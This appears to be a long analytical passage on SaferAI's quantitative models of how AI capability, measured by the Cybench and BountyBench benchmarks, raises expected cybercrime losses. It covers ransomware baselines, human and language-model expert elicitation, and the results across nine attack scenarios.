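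The figures also vary widely from year to year. For companies with revenue under $10 million, Sophos's average recovery cost rose from $160,000 to $1.2 million in one year. For those with $10 million to $50 million, the average was $1.5 million in the 2024 survey, more than twice the figure in the model. Changes this large may result as much from differences in which companies answered the survey as from changes in what gangs did.

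There is almost no data on failed attacks. Criminals advertise their successes, and victims may not notice or report failed attempts. The published counts of "attempts" seem to include every phishing email or scan. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each of the 3,000 people in the modellers' count. That number is useless for estimating how often a gang seriously tries to break into a company. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could use private incident records like those Google DeepMind had.

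Only one outside expert reviewed each baseline. The modellers usually accepted the expert's proposed changes, but they acknowledge that reviewers who receive a finished model may stay close to its numbers. Having several experts build separate models and then reconcile them would avoid this but cost more. A single reviewer also cannot show how much experts disagree, so the ranges in the baseline mostly reflect the modellers' own sense of how wrong they might be. For instance, the low estimate for attempts is about a third of the best estimate.

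It is also unclear how free of AI this baseline is. The modellers define it as a baseline in which any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the model. They argue that most of their data predate widespread use of AI by criminals, and note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. That score shows AI was weak, but it doesn't rule out that AI was useful to attackers. The ransom and recovery figures also come from 2025 reports. If AI had already made some of those attacks more damaging, the baseline is too high.

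These problems also affect estimates of worldwide cybercrime damage. GovAI describes earlier estimates as spanning multiple orders of magnitude. It made its own estimate by scaling up figures from Western countries by the size of other economies, because comparable data from elsewhere are lacking.

### Which input moves the total most

A simple way to compare the inputs is to set each one to its low and high estimates while keeping the rest at their most likely values. Murray and colleagues do not publish this calculation, but their estimates are enough to do it:

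| Input | Low to high | Total at low | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 to 40 | $10 million | $410 million |
| Attempts per gang | 75 to 500 | $38 million | $256 million |
| Recovery cost | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $58 million | $209 million |
| Execution | 20% to 90% | $41 million | $184 million |
| Initial access | 25% to 90% | $43 million | $154 million |
| Privilege escalation | 25% to 90% | $37 million | $132 million |
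| Ransom | $50,000 to $400,000 | $88 million | $132 million |
| Lateral movement | 50% to 80% | $79 million | $126 million |

None of the other five tactics changes the total by more than a quarter. The number of gangs has by far the largest effect, and its high value is forty times its low value. The effect would be even larger if the range allowed for error in the figure of 700 affiliates.

The table understates the importance of the chance of success because it splits that chance across nine tactics. Setting all nine to their low values gives a 0.1% chance of success and a loss of under $2 million, while setting them all to their high values gives 43% and about $680 million. If the errors in different tactics were unrelated, such extremes would be very unlikely, and a rough calculation puts the high estimate for overall success at about 12 times the low one. That range is wider than those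 for attempts or damage, but much narrower than the one for the number of gangs.

Murray and colleagues measured the sources of uncertainty another way, by calculating how much the whole distribution of losses changes once one of the four risk factors is known. Across their nine scenarios, all four contributed about equally. In the small-company baseline, the number of gangs has the widest range, but even if the exact number were known, the high estimate of the yearly loss would still be nearly 30 times the low one, by the same rough calculation.

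## How benchmark scores and expert judgement change the estimates

The baseline covers gangs that get no useful help from AI. To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI's modellers told cybersecurity experts the hardest benchmark task an AI system could solve and asked them for a new value for each risk factor. For example, an expert might learn that a gang has an AI system that can find a certain flaw in a web server and every easier flaw in the benchmark. The expert then estimates how often that gang would get into a small company's network.

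Experts repeat this estimate for tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve from benchmark results to risk. When a new AI system appears, anyone can test it and read the risk off the curve without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues chose the design partly for this reason. It also covers AI systems that do not exist yet. The design's weak point is that experts have to judge what solving a practice task implies about committing a crime.

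### Two benchmarks out of 24

The modellers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for five properties:

- Current AI systems could not yet solve all the tasks.
- Other researchers used and trusted the benchmark.
- The tasks resembled steps in real attacks.
- The scoring was fixed, so that the same result always meant the same ability.
- The tasks could be put in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues kept Cybench and BountyBench from the 24 benchmarks they considered. They rejected most of the others because the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble an attack, or because a language model graded the answers.

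Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation. It lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, from a few minutes to more than 24 hours, and SaferAI uses this time to measure difficulty. The measure is noisy, since some puzzles take a long time because they are tedious, and the fastest team may be very different from a typical one.

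BountyBench tests whether AI systems can detect, exploit or patch 40 real software flaws that companies paid people for finding. The benchmark has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modellers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways. It scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long a human would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The modellers merged the four rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks as a check.

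SaferAI uses only BountyBench's detection results, because detection is the hardest task and, in the modellers' view, the most relevant. Its relevance is debatable for the ransomware scenario, in which the gang breaks in through a known flaw. Exploitation seems a closer match, and AI was much better at it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) lists BountyBench's published scores as of December 2025. The best scores were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for patching.

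The estimate for each risk factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. In the ransomware model, BountyBench informs the estimates for initial access, execution, privilege escalation, the number of gangs and the number of attempts. Cybench informs those for lateral movement, encryption, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Some of these links are weak. The modellers linked the chance of payment to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might improve a gang's bargaining position. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for that factor or for lateral movement.

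### From a score to a setting

The network requires as input the hardest task that an AI system can solve. Because AI systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, Murray and colleagues needed rules for converting a set of results into one task.

For Cybench, the researchers started from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 puzzles that Anthropic ran, or about 20. They assumed it would have failed the puzzles Anthropic didn't run, and credited it with the 20 easiest of the 42 in the benchmark's online collection. The hardest of those 20 took the fastest human team 45 minutes. Simulated experts had given estimates for a 43-minute puzzle, so their models used that one. The human experts had considered fewer puzzles, and the hardest one under 45 minutes took only 11, so the two groups' "state of the art" is not quite the same AI system.

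For BountyBench, the best result came from OpenAI's o3 model working through the company's Codex coding tool. It found five flaws, with up to three tries at each, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's order of difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers then counted up from the easiest task until the ranks came as close to 113 as possible without exceeding it:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

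The modellers therefore treated the AI system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. For the human experts' estimates, they used a flaw in the chat program LibreChat. They describe it as 13th in the ranking, but their table lists it as 16th, which is outside the 14 easiest.

These choices define the state-of-the-art setting, which represents the best benchmark results the team had found by October 2025. The saturated setting represents an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks on which experts gave estimates. Those tasks are the 38th of the 42 Cybench puzzles and the last of the 47 flaws in SaferAI's BountyBench ranking. Both settings assume that no safeguards prevent attackers from using the AI system's full capabilities.

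### The pilot study

SaferAI had already tried the method on a smaller scale. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used one benchmark, Cybench, to estimate the chance of success at one step of one attack. In the scenario, criminals have sent targeted phishing emails to a large American company and now need working malware. Professional forecasters estimated that, without AI, they succeed at this step 25% of the time.

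The experts met online for two hours and spent 15 minutes on each of five puzzles. The fastest human solve times for these puzzles ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

The second range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. For the easiest puzzle, everyone's final answer was between 25.5% and 30%. For a puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group answered 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both answered 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware development, unlike an isolated puzzle,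 consists of many connected problems, and that using an AI system well is a rare skill.

Five people are too few to show which view is more common among experts. Nine had attended, but two left early and the team excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The disagreement is still informative, because both groups had the same facts about the AI system and better measurements of how well AI solves puzzles would not have resolved it. Murray and colleagues concluded that the field needed tests closer to real attacks and that more capture-the-flag puzzles would not help. Their larger study nine months later added BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, but still used Cybench for half of the ransomware estimates.

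### Nine experts and one scenario

For the larger study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the small-company ransomware scenario, answering 50 questions per round and briefly explaining each answer.

Between the two rounds, the participants discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The workshop was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the participants did not have to agree. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

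For initial access, the experts thought that solving the easier BountyBench tasks would make little difference. They expected a jump once an AI system could exploit the kind of flaw that lets a gang into a network, and little change after that. They disagreed more about lateral movement. Some thought AI would struggle to improve on what skilled humans already do, while others pointed out that the harder Cybench puzzles take people hours of trial and error, which an AI system could do for them.

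Experts' estimates of the number of gangs depended on what they thought keeps people out of ransomware. Several argued that the main obstacle is getting accepted by an operator, which AI does not make easier, and mentioned that LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others thought newcomers could work without an operator by using old, freely available ransomware code, though victims may be less likely to take an unknown gang seriously.

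The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some answers were strange. One expert gave a value for a risk factor that was a third of the baseline, which would mean AI made attackers much worse off, and another gave the same estimate for every task from the easiest to the hardest. Because the simulation picks each of the nine experts equally often, one expert's misreading affects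 11% of its runs.

Estimates rose faster with BountyBench difficulty than with Cybench difficulty. BountyBench may be the better guide to real attacks, or the five tasks chosen from it may span a wider range of difficulty. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Simulated experts

Repeating the human study for all nine scenarios at the same price would have cost about $90,000, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It prompted the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to take on five expert roles: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

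The prompt gives the model the baseline values and sets out a fixed series of steps. The model breaks the benchmark task into parts, rates their difficulty, assesses how being able to do the task would affect the attack, and makes a first estimate. It then works out what its range implies and gives a final answer. The modellers used a single round because a second made little difference. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

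The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

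Multiplying the estimates together can turn moderate differences into such a large gap. If the simulated experts' figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each 54% lower than the human experts' figures, the product would be about a tenth as large, even if the probabilities were identical. Murray and colleagues accept that their results for the other eight scenarios may be too low for this reason.

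The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups saw the baseline values, most of which were between 50% and 80%, which limited how far their estimates could move. An estimator that stayed near the baseline would have been fairly close to a cautious human panel without knowing much about AI.

In some places, the simulated experts' total risk fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is illogical because, according to the prompt, the AI system can also do all the easier tasks. The model's estimates may reflect how relevant a particular task seemed to the attack step, or they may track difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking. The human experts' totals rose steadily, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged this pattern.

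The simulated experts' estimates also differed less from one another than the human experts' did. In some scenarios, they replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. That alone lowers the mean, which partly explains why two of the nine models gave a lower risk with AI than without it.

### The same study with other language models

Lorenz and Fritz, at the German research centre CISPA, repeated both the pilot and the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report. They used two rounds of estimates and five personas adapted from SaferAI's. The ransomware study took 11 minutes with either model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1.

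Their results suggest that only some language models tend to be cautious when estimating quantities. The table shows the estimates for an AI system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks. SaferAI's figures are the most likely values, the others are medians, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Source of estimate | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
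| Baseline, no AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| SaferAI's simulated experts (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 18 | 250 | 4,500 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's answers to the same questions differed by a factor of 19, and their explanations do not account for the gap. Both mention the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware operators. But GPT-5.1 treated an AI system that solves the whole benchmark as something like a fairly senior assistant, while Opus 4.1 assumed it would let many more people do the technical work.

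The choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models barely changed. SaferAI ran all its personas on one model, so their agreement is poor evidence that the estimates are right.

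Ambiguous instructions caused another gap between the personas and the human experts. The worksheet listed a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000, followed by a question about the average ransom. In both panels, four of the five personas started from the product of the two, $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

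Before the question was reworded, one Opus 4.1 persona had read it as intended and answered $575,000. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that the others were far lower, so the discussion spread a mistake it was supposed to correct. The researchers could find the problem because they had a record of the model's reasoning, and they could fix it by rerunning the study the same day. Repeating a study that quickly with nine busy specialists would be impossible.

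Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's benchmark score, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, much better than guessing the average of the other systems' scores. The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, so the panels were using real knowledge about AI systems.

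However, estimating a missing benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than estimating how many gangs will take up ransomware. The personas' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In SaferAI's models, the width of a range affects the expected loss, so ranges that are too narrow would distort the result even if the best guesses were good.

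### The ransomware gang with AI

SaferAI's published uplifted values for the small-company ransomware scenario come from the simulated experts, so they are probably somewhat low, given the comparison above. The table gives the most likely value of each factor that AI was allowed to change.

| Factor | Baseline | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
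| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

With discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration held at their baseline values, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to 10.3% in the state-of-the-art setting and 13.2% in the saturated one. Multiplying the most likely values, as Murray and colleagues did to get their $102 million baseline, gives:

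State of the art: 12 × 215 × 0.103 × $0.92 million = $244 million a year

Saturated: 18 × 250 × 0.132 × $0.95 million = $564 million a year

The estimated loss more than doubles in the first case and grows to about five and a half times the baseline in the second. The chance of success contributes most to the increase in both cases, although no single tactic gains more than 17 percentage points. Damage per attack contributes least in the saturated setting. The simulated experts reasoned that a small company can pay only a limited amount, however capable the gang's software is.

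SaferAI's own totals for this scenario are quite different, at $103 million for the state of the art and $196 million for saturation. The first figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a lopsided distribution of simulated losses, while the baseline is a product of most likely values. The small gap between them therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added nothing. The same problem affects the chance of success, for which SaferAI lists a most likely value of 1.6% with state-of-the-art AI, apparently far below the 6.4% without it.

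The ranges around these totals are wide. In the state-of-the-art setting, 90% of the simulated losses lie between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, and in the saturated setting between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The two ranges largely overlap because the simulated experts' uncertainty about the scenario is much larger than the difference they expect a better AI system to make.

Three values in the table are lower in the saturated setting than in the state-of-the-art one. The drops in execution and in the ransom are tiny. The chance of payment falls from 34% to 30%, but its range hardly changes, so the fall may only reflect how hard it is to locate the peak of a broad distribution. The human experts' ransom estimates show no such drop. Their first-round median was $550,000 for the two easiest puzzles and then rose to $750,000 for the hardest.

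### From puzzles to crimes

Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, which is a serious gap for phishing and invoice fraud and also affects ransom negotiations. Murray and colleagues list this among the limitations they want to fix. For now, they assume that an AI system with better hacking skills will also be better at other parts of an attack.

The human experts discussed whether that assumption still holds. AI systems used to get most of their abilities from pre-training, in which they learn from large amounts of text, so a system that was good at programming was usually good at writing too. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for solving particular kinds of problems. If they concentrate on mathematics and code, a system can improve greatly at those without becoming more persuasive. A rise in its Cybench score would then be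 weak evidence about phishing, and the risk models would overestimate the uplift it provides. They could also underestimate the uplift from a system that became much more persuasive without improving at hacking.

A more basic objection is that no data connect a benchmark score to the outcome of real attacks, so the whole curve is opinion. Murray and colleagues agree that direct measurement would be better, such as a controlled uplift study comparing the success rates of people attacking a test system with and without AI. They reply that such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer. These studies can also test only existing AI systems, while the benchmark method gives estimates for future ones.

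The reply is convincing for state espionage but less so for common crime. Researchers could give people with ordinary technical skills a practice network resembling a small company's and measure how often they gain administrator rights with and without an AI system. Even one such result would give experts a measured point on the curve from which to extrapolate. The pilot study recommended uplift studies to settle disagreements like the one between its two groups.

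Benchmark scores may also be of little use for judging the newest models. In the 2026 forum discussion of SaferAI's work, one commenter doubted that Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were very informative about its potential impact. The same commenter proposed giving experts a detailed description of an AI system and asking them to estimate the total damage. Krys, one of SaferAI's modellers, conceded that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some experts had complained that the benchmark task in a question had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

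A detailed description of an AI system would give experts more to work with, but each new model would require a new description and another consultation with the experts. SaferAI's curve avoids this work by reducing an AI system to two numbers, which is worthwhile only if systems with the same two numbers pose roughly the same risk.

### Has AI reached the saturated setting?

The state-of-the-art setting is now more than a year old. It was probably too low even when SaferAI chose it, because BountyBench's public results did not include the newest models. All ten AI systems in the list that Lorenz and Fritz retrieved in December 2025 used models from the first half of that year or earlier. On Cybench, which had newer results, the best scores had risen from about 20% for early-2025 models to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn.

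The strongest models of late 2026 have probably reached the saturated setting on Cybench. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in some trials, a much more demanding test than the 43-minute puzzle in the state-of-the-art setting. Irregular also reports that AI models are saturating many established benchmarks. It is less clear whether the strongest models have reached the saturated setting on BountyBench, which requires finding, without hints, the flaw that SaferAI ranks as the hardest of 47. The best detection score, 12.5%, came from an April 2025 model and is too old to show whether current models can do this.

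If current models have reached both limits, the $564 million estimate for the ransomware scenario applies to them, not the $244 million one. The curve also ends there, so a more capable AI system would get the same score and the same estimated risk, even if it could help a gang much more. SaferAI would then have to replace or extend the two benchmarks, which it selected partly because AI could not yet solve all of their tasks.

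Krys writes that SaferAI is working on adding other risk indicators, including cyber ranges (simulated networks like the one in the 32-step test), transcript analysis, incident databases and other public evidence. A cyber range would help most with lateral movement, because the AI system has to find its way from machine to machine, which few Cybench puzzles require. Transcripts could show whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or made a careless mistake that a human partner would have caught. Incident records would be the first indicator to come from real crimes, though they would cover only AI use that somebody noticed.

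More indicators also mean more questions for experts. With five levels on each of three tests, an expert who had to consider every combination would face 125 questions for a single risk factor. Murray and colleagues suggest that modellers could ask only about combinations that are likely to increase the risk. Or they could add a hidden variable to the network, such as general hacking ability, and infer its level from all the tests together. Experts would then estimate each risk factor for a few levels of that ability. Modellers who knew how a new test's scores related to the hidden variable could add the test without asking the experts any more questions.

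## What the nine models report

In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the expected annual loss is higher when attackers have the AI of autumn 2025 than when they have no AI. It is lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Across the models, the expected loss is higher in the saturated setting, in which the AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks used, than in the state-of-the-art setting. Simulated experts supplied most of the estimates of AI's effect. Some of the results, including part of the decrease in those two scenarios, come from how these experts stated their uncertainty rather than from what they expected AI to do.

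### Expected losses in the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues publish the increases as bar charts without numerical values. Each bar shows the mean loss with AI divided by the mean loss without it. The table gives the direction of change between the baseline and the state-of-the-art setting.

| Scenario | Expected annual loss | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | Higher, by the largest multiple of the nine | Higher |
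| Data theft with bought credentials | Higher | Not higher |
| Initial access broker | Higher | Higher |
| Denial of service | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small firm | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firm | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage, small utility | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage, large utility | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | Lower | Not higher |

The only dollar results with AI are the $103 million and $196 million for ransomware against small firms, which aren't comparable with the $102 million baseline. But Murray and colleagues list a most likely value and a 90% range for every factor, which is enough for a rough estimate of the means. The next table shows estimates from the PERT formula, using the ends of each range as the minimum and maximum. The four tactics that SaferAI did not ask experts about stay at their baseline values.

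| Mean value, small-firm ransomware | Baseline | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 13.5 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 229 | 253 | 297 |
| Chance of success | 5.7% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.92 million | $1.05 million | $1.04 million |
| Expected annual loss | $162 million | about $380 million | about $730 million |

Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of autumn 2025 multiplies the expected loss by about 2.3, and an AI that saturates both benchmarks multiplies it by about 4.5. The human panel expected much larger increases.

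Invoice fraud has the largest increase in the state-of-the-art setting. The reason given by the simulated experts is that AI systems can already write personalised emails and can collect and process information about the people an attacker wants to deceive. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests these skills. The largest increase in the study therefore depends mainly on the prior assumptions of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about AI and phishing, and hardly at all on the benchmark results. Anterola and colleagues also attributed most of AI's added harm to low-skill crime, but they assumed the success rates themselves, so their result only weakly supports this one.

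For sabotage of a large utility, the simulated experts described something closer to a threshold. They consistently wrote that the AI of autumn 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They thought an AI that saturated the benchmarks probably could, which would make the attack more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues often found explanations of this kind, in which one narrow obstacle holds attackers back until AI becomes good enough to remove it.

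The results show no steady relation between attackers' skill and the help they get from AI. Nine scenarios would be unlikely to reveal one, because the targets and methods vary along with the attackers. Only one scenario involves amateurs and only one involves attackers at the highest tier, so a difference between them could equally come from what they steal, which is an invoice payment in the first and missile designs in the second. The two ransomware scenarios have the same gang and method, yet their results change in opposite directions in the state-of-the-art setting, so either the target matters a great deal or the estimates are noisy.

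A large multiple also doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in losses. Tripling an annual loss of $10 million adds $20 million, while raising an annual loss of $1 billion by a tenth adds $100 million. Without dollar baselines for the other eight scenarios, readers can't tell from these charts where AI adds the most damage.

The nine models also do not add up to a figure for all cybercrime, which a developer deciding on a release would want. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, and that covering much more of the total risk with the same accuracy would take many more models.

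### Why two scenarios improve with AI

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls in espionage and large-firm ransomware, and think they work together.

The first is that the simulated experts expected the AI of autumn 2025 to get in the way of highly skilled spies, and sometimes to mislead them. They made a similar argument about the size of the ransom a gang could get from a large firm. They acknowledged that a leading state's hackers could probably keep such problems small, but small reductions compound when a model multiplies many factors. If ten factors each fall by 3%, the expected loss falls by 26%.

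The models compare a world where attackers get no help from AI with one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully, so attackers cannot respond to friction by dropping the AI. A real intelligence service that found an AI tool unhelpful would go back to its old methods, and the expected loss would return to the baseline. The loss could stay below the baseline only if the attackers failed to notice that the tool was hurting them.

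The second reason is statistical. The simulated experts' narrower, more symmetrical ranges lower the mean wherever the baseline has a long upper tail.

Suppose the modellers think there are most likely 20 gangs, but possibly as few as 10 or as many as 90. The PERT formula gives a mean of 30. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the number to 22, with a range from 16 to 28, which gives a mean of 22. The best guess rises by 10%, but the mean falls by 27%. If the estimates for the number of attempts and the damage per attack change by the same proportions, the expected loss falls by 61%. Multiplying the three best guesses instead would give a 33% increase.

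This second cause is almost entirely an artefact. The baseline range is wide because nobody knows how many gangs there are, and that uncertainty remains when the gangs have an AI system. Someone who thinks there could be 90 gangs without AI, and that AI attracts more, should think there could be more than 90 with it. A narrower range would make sense only if AI ruled out the extreme values, and Murray and colleagues report no argument that it does.

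They do not separate the two causes, so it is unclear whether friction alone would have produced either fall. One way to find out would be to ask experts for a multiplier, such as "10% more gangs", and apply it to the whole baseline distribution, so that the upper tail moves with the best guess. Until someone does this, it is safer to read the two falls as a sign that the simulated experts expected little or no help from the AI of autumn 2025 in these scenarios. The falls are poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer from spies or ransomware.

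The same problem affects scenarios in which the total rises. In the models of data theft, access brokers and denial of service, some factors fall, but others rise by enough to increase the total. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls to this problem, so these totals may be too low.

However, narrowing a range can also raise the mean. In the small-firm ransomware model, the baseline chance of privilege escalation is most likely 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%, which gives a mean of about 66%. Narrowing the range to between 60% and 80% with the same best guess would raise the mean to 70%, so the attacker's chance of success would appear to rise by four percentage points. Part of an estimated increase in the chance of success can therefore come from the narrower range alone.

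The small-firm ransomware figures are a mild real example. Between the state-of-the-art and saturated settings, the most likely recovery cost rises by 8%, but the top of the range falls from $1.84 million to $1.53 million, so the estimated mean rises by less than 1%. This is one reason damage per success in the table above does not grow between the two settings. The simulated experts were not always overconfident, though. Their range for the number of gangs in the state-of-the-art setting, about 4 to 58, is wider in absolute terms than the baseline's 1 to 40.

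### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift and volume uplift as ratios:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker without AI)

A ratio of 1 means no change. In the rough estimate for small-firm ransomware, efficacy uplift is about 1.4 in the state-of-the-art setting and 1.8 in the saturated one, while volume uplift is about 1.5 and 2.2. The change in expected loss is the product of these two ratios and the change in damage per success. In the state-of-the-art setting, expected loss increases by a factor of 1.38 × 1.49 × 1.14, or about 2.3.

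The AI of autumn 2025 raises the chance of success in seven scenarios, all except data theft and espionage. A saturating AI raises it further in every scenario except espionage, where the two AI settings give about the same result. As with total loss, the gain does not consistently rise or fall with the attacker's skill.

The number of attacks also generally rises, with the largest increases in invoice fraud and data theft at both levels of AI. Espionage is again an exception, with fewer attacks in the state-of-the-art setting, probably for the same two reasons that its total falls.

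Data theft shows why it helps to keep the two ratios separate. With the AI of autumn 2025, attackers make many more attempts, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A clinic or law firm would need to handle more attacks of about the same quality. If efficacy had risen instead, the clinic or firm would face the same number of attacks but stop fewer of them, and its existing defences might no longer be enough.

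For ransomware attacks on large firms, the chance of success rises but the expected loss falls, so there must be fewer attacks, less damage per attack, or both. The simulated experts' doubts about ransom payments suggest that lower damage explains at least part of the fall.

Target uplift has no formula, so Murray and colleagues look for it in the two pairs of small and large targets. It would suggest target uplift if the numbers of attackers and successful attacks rose faster for the large target than for the small one.

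| Pair | Number of attackers | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Grows for small firms, hardly changes for large ones | Large increase for small firms, modest increase for large ones |
| Sabotage | Grows more for the large utility, mainly between the state-of-the-art and saturated settings | Grows less for the large utility |

The ransomware pair shows no sign of target uplift. In the sabotage pair, a more capable AI draws relatively more attackers to the large utility, but successful attacks still increase more at the small one. This could be an early form of target uplift in which more groups try a hard target before many succeed. A few imprecise estimates could also produce this pattern by chance.

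The ransomware comparison has another weakness. Murray and colleagues say narrow ranges lowered the results of two models, and large-firm ransomware is one of them. If the simulated experts narrowed the ranges more for large firms than for small ones, the large-firm numbers would grow more slowly even if AI helped attacks on both equally. So the comparison doesn't rule out target uplift.

### Dividing the increase among the risk factors

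When several factors rise together, the share of the added loss attributed to each depends on the order in which they are changed. Suppose a scenario costs $10 million a year, and AI doubles the number of attacks and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The loss triples to $30 million. If the number of attacks changes first, it adds $10 million and the chance of success adds another $10 million. If the chance of success changes first, it adds $5 million and the number of attacks adds $15 million.

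Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly, average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be changed. Here, the method attributes $12.5 million (62.5%) to the number of attacks and $7.5 million (37.5%) to the chance of success.

Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the loss. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order and no averaging is necessary. A factor's contribution is simply:

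log(mean with AI ÷ mean without AI)

In the example, the contributions are log 2 and log 1.5, which make up 63% and 37% of their sum. The result is almost the same as before and much easier to calculate. A factor that falls gets a negative contribution. To compare scenarios, the researchers divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions.

Applied to the estimated means for small-firm ransomware, the method gives these shares of the increase:

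| Risk factor | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 38% | 38% |
| Number of gangs | 35% | 36% |
| Damage per success | 15% | 8% |
| Attempts per gang | 12% | 17% |

No factor consistently contributes the most across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounts for most of the increase in one scenario may contribute nothing in another, or even lower the total. The factors' shares of the increase are less extreme in the saturated setting. Murray and colleagues conclude that AI helps with both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

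The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest contributor in any scenario. The simulated experts accepted that AI would speed up slow technical work, but they said that more attacks would give the police more chances to identify the gang, and that each attack needs infrastructure the gang may not have. In the small-firm ransomware model, they added that people would still have to check what the AI produced. These reasons seem sound for a ransomware gang, which has to deal with every victim individually, but they apply less well to crimes that a criminal could automate from start to finish.

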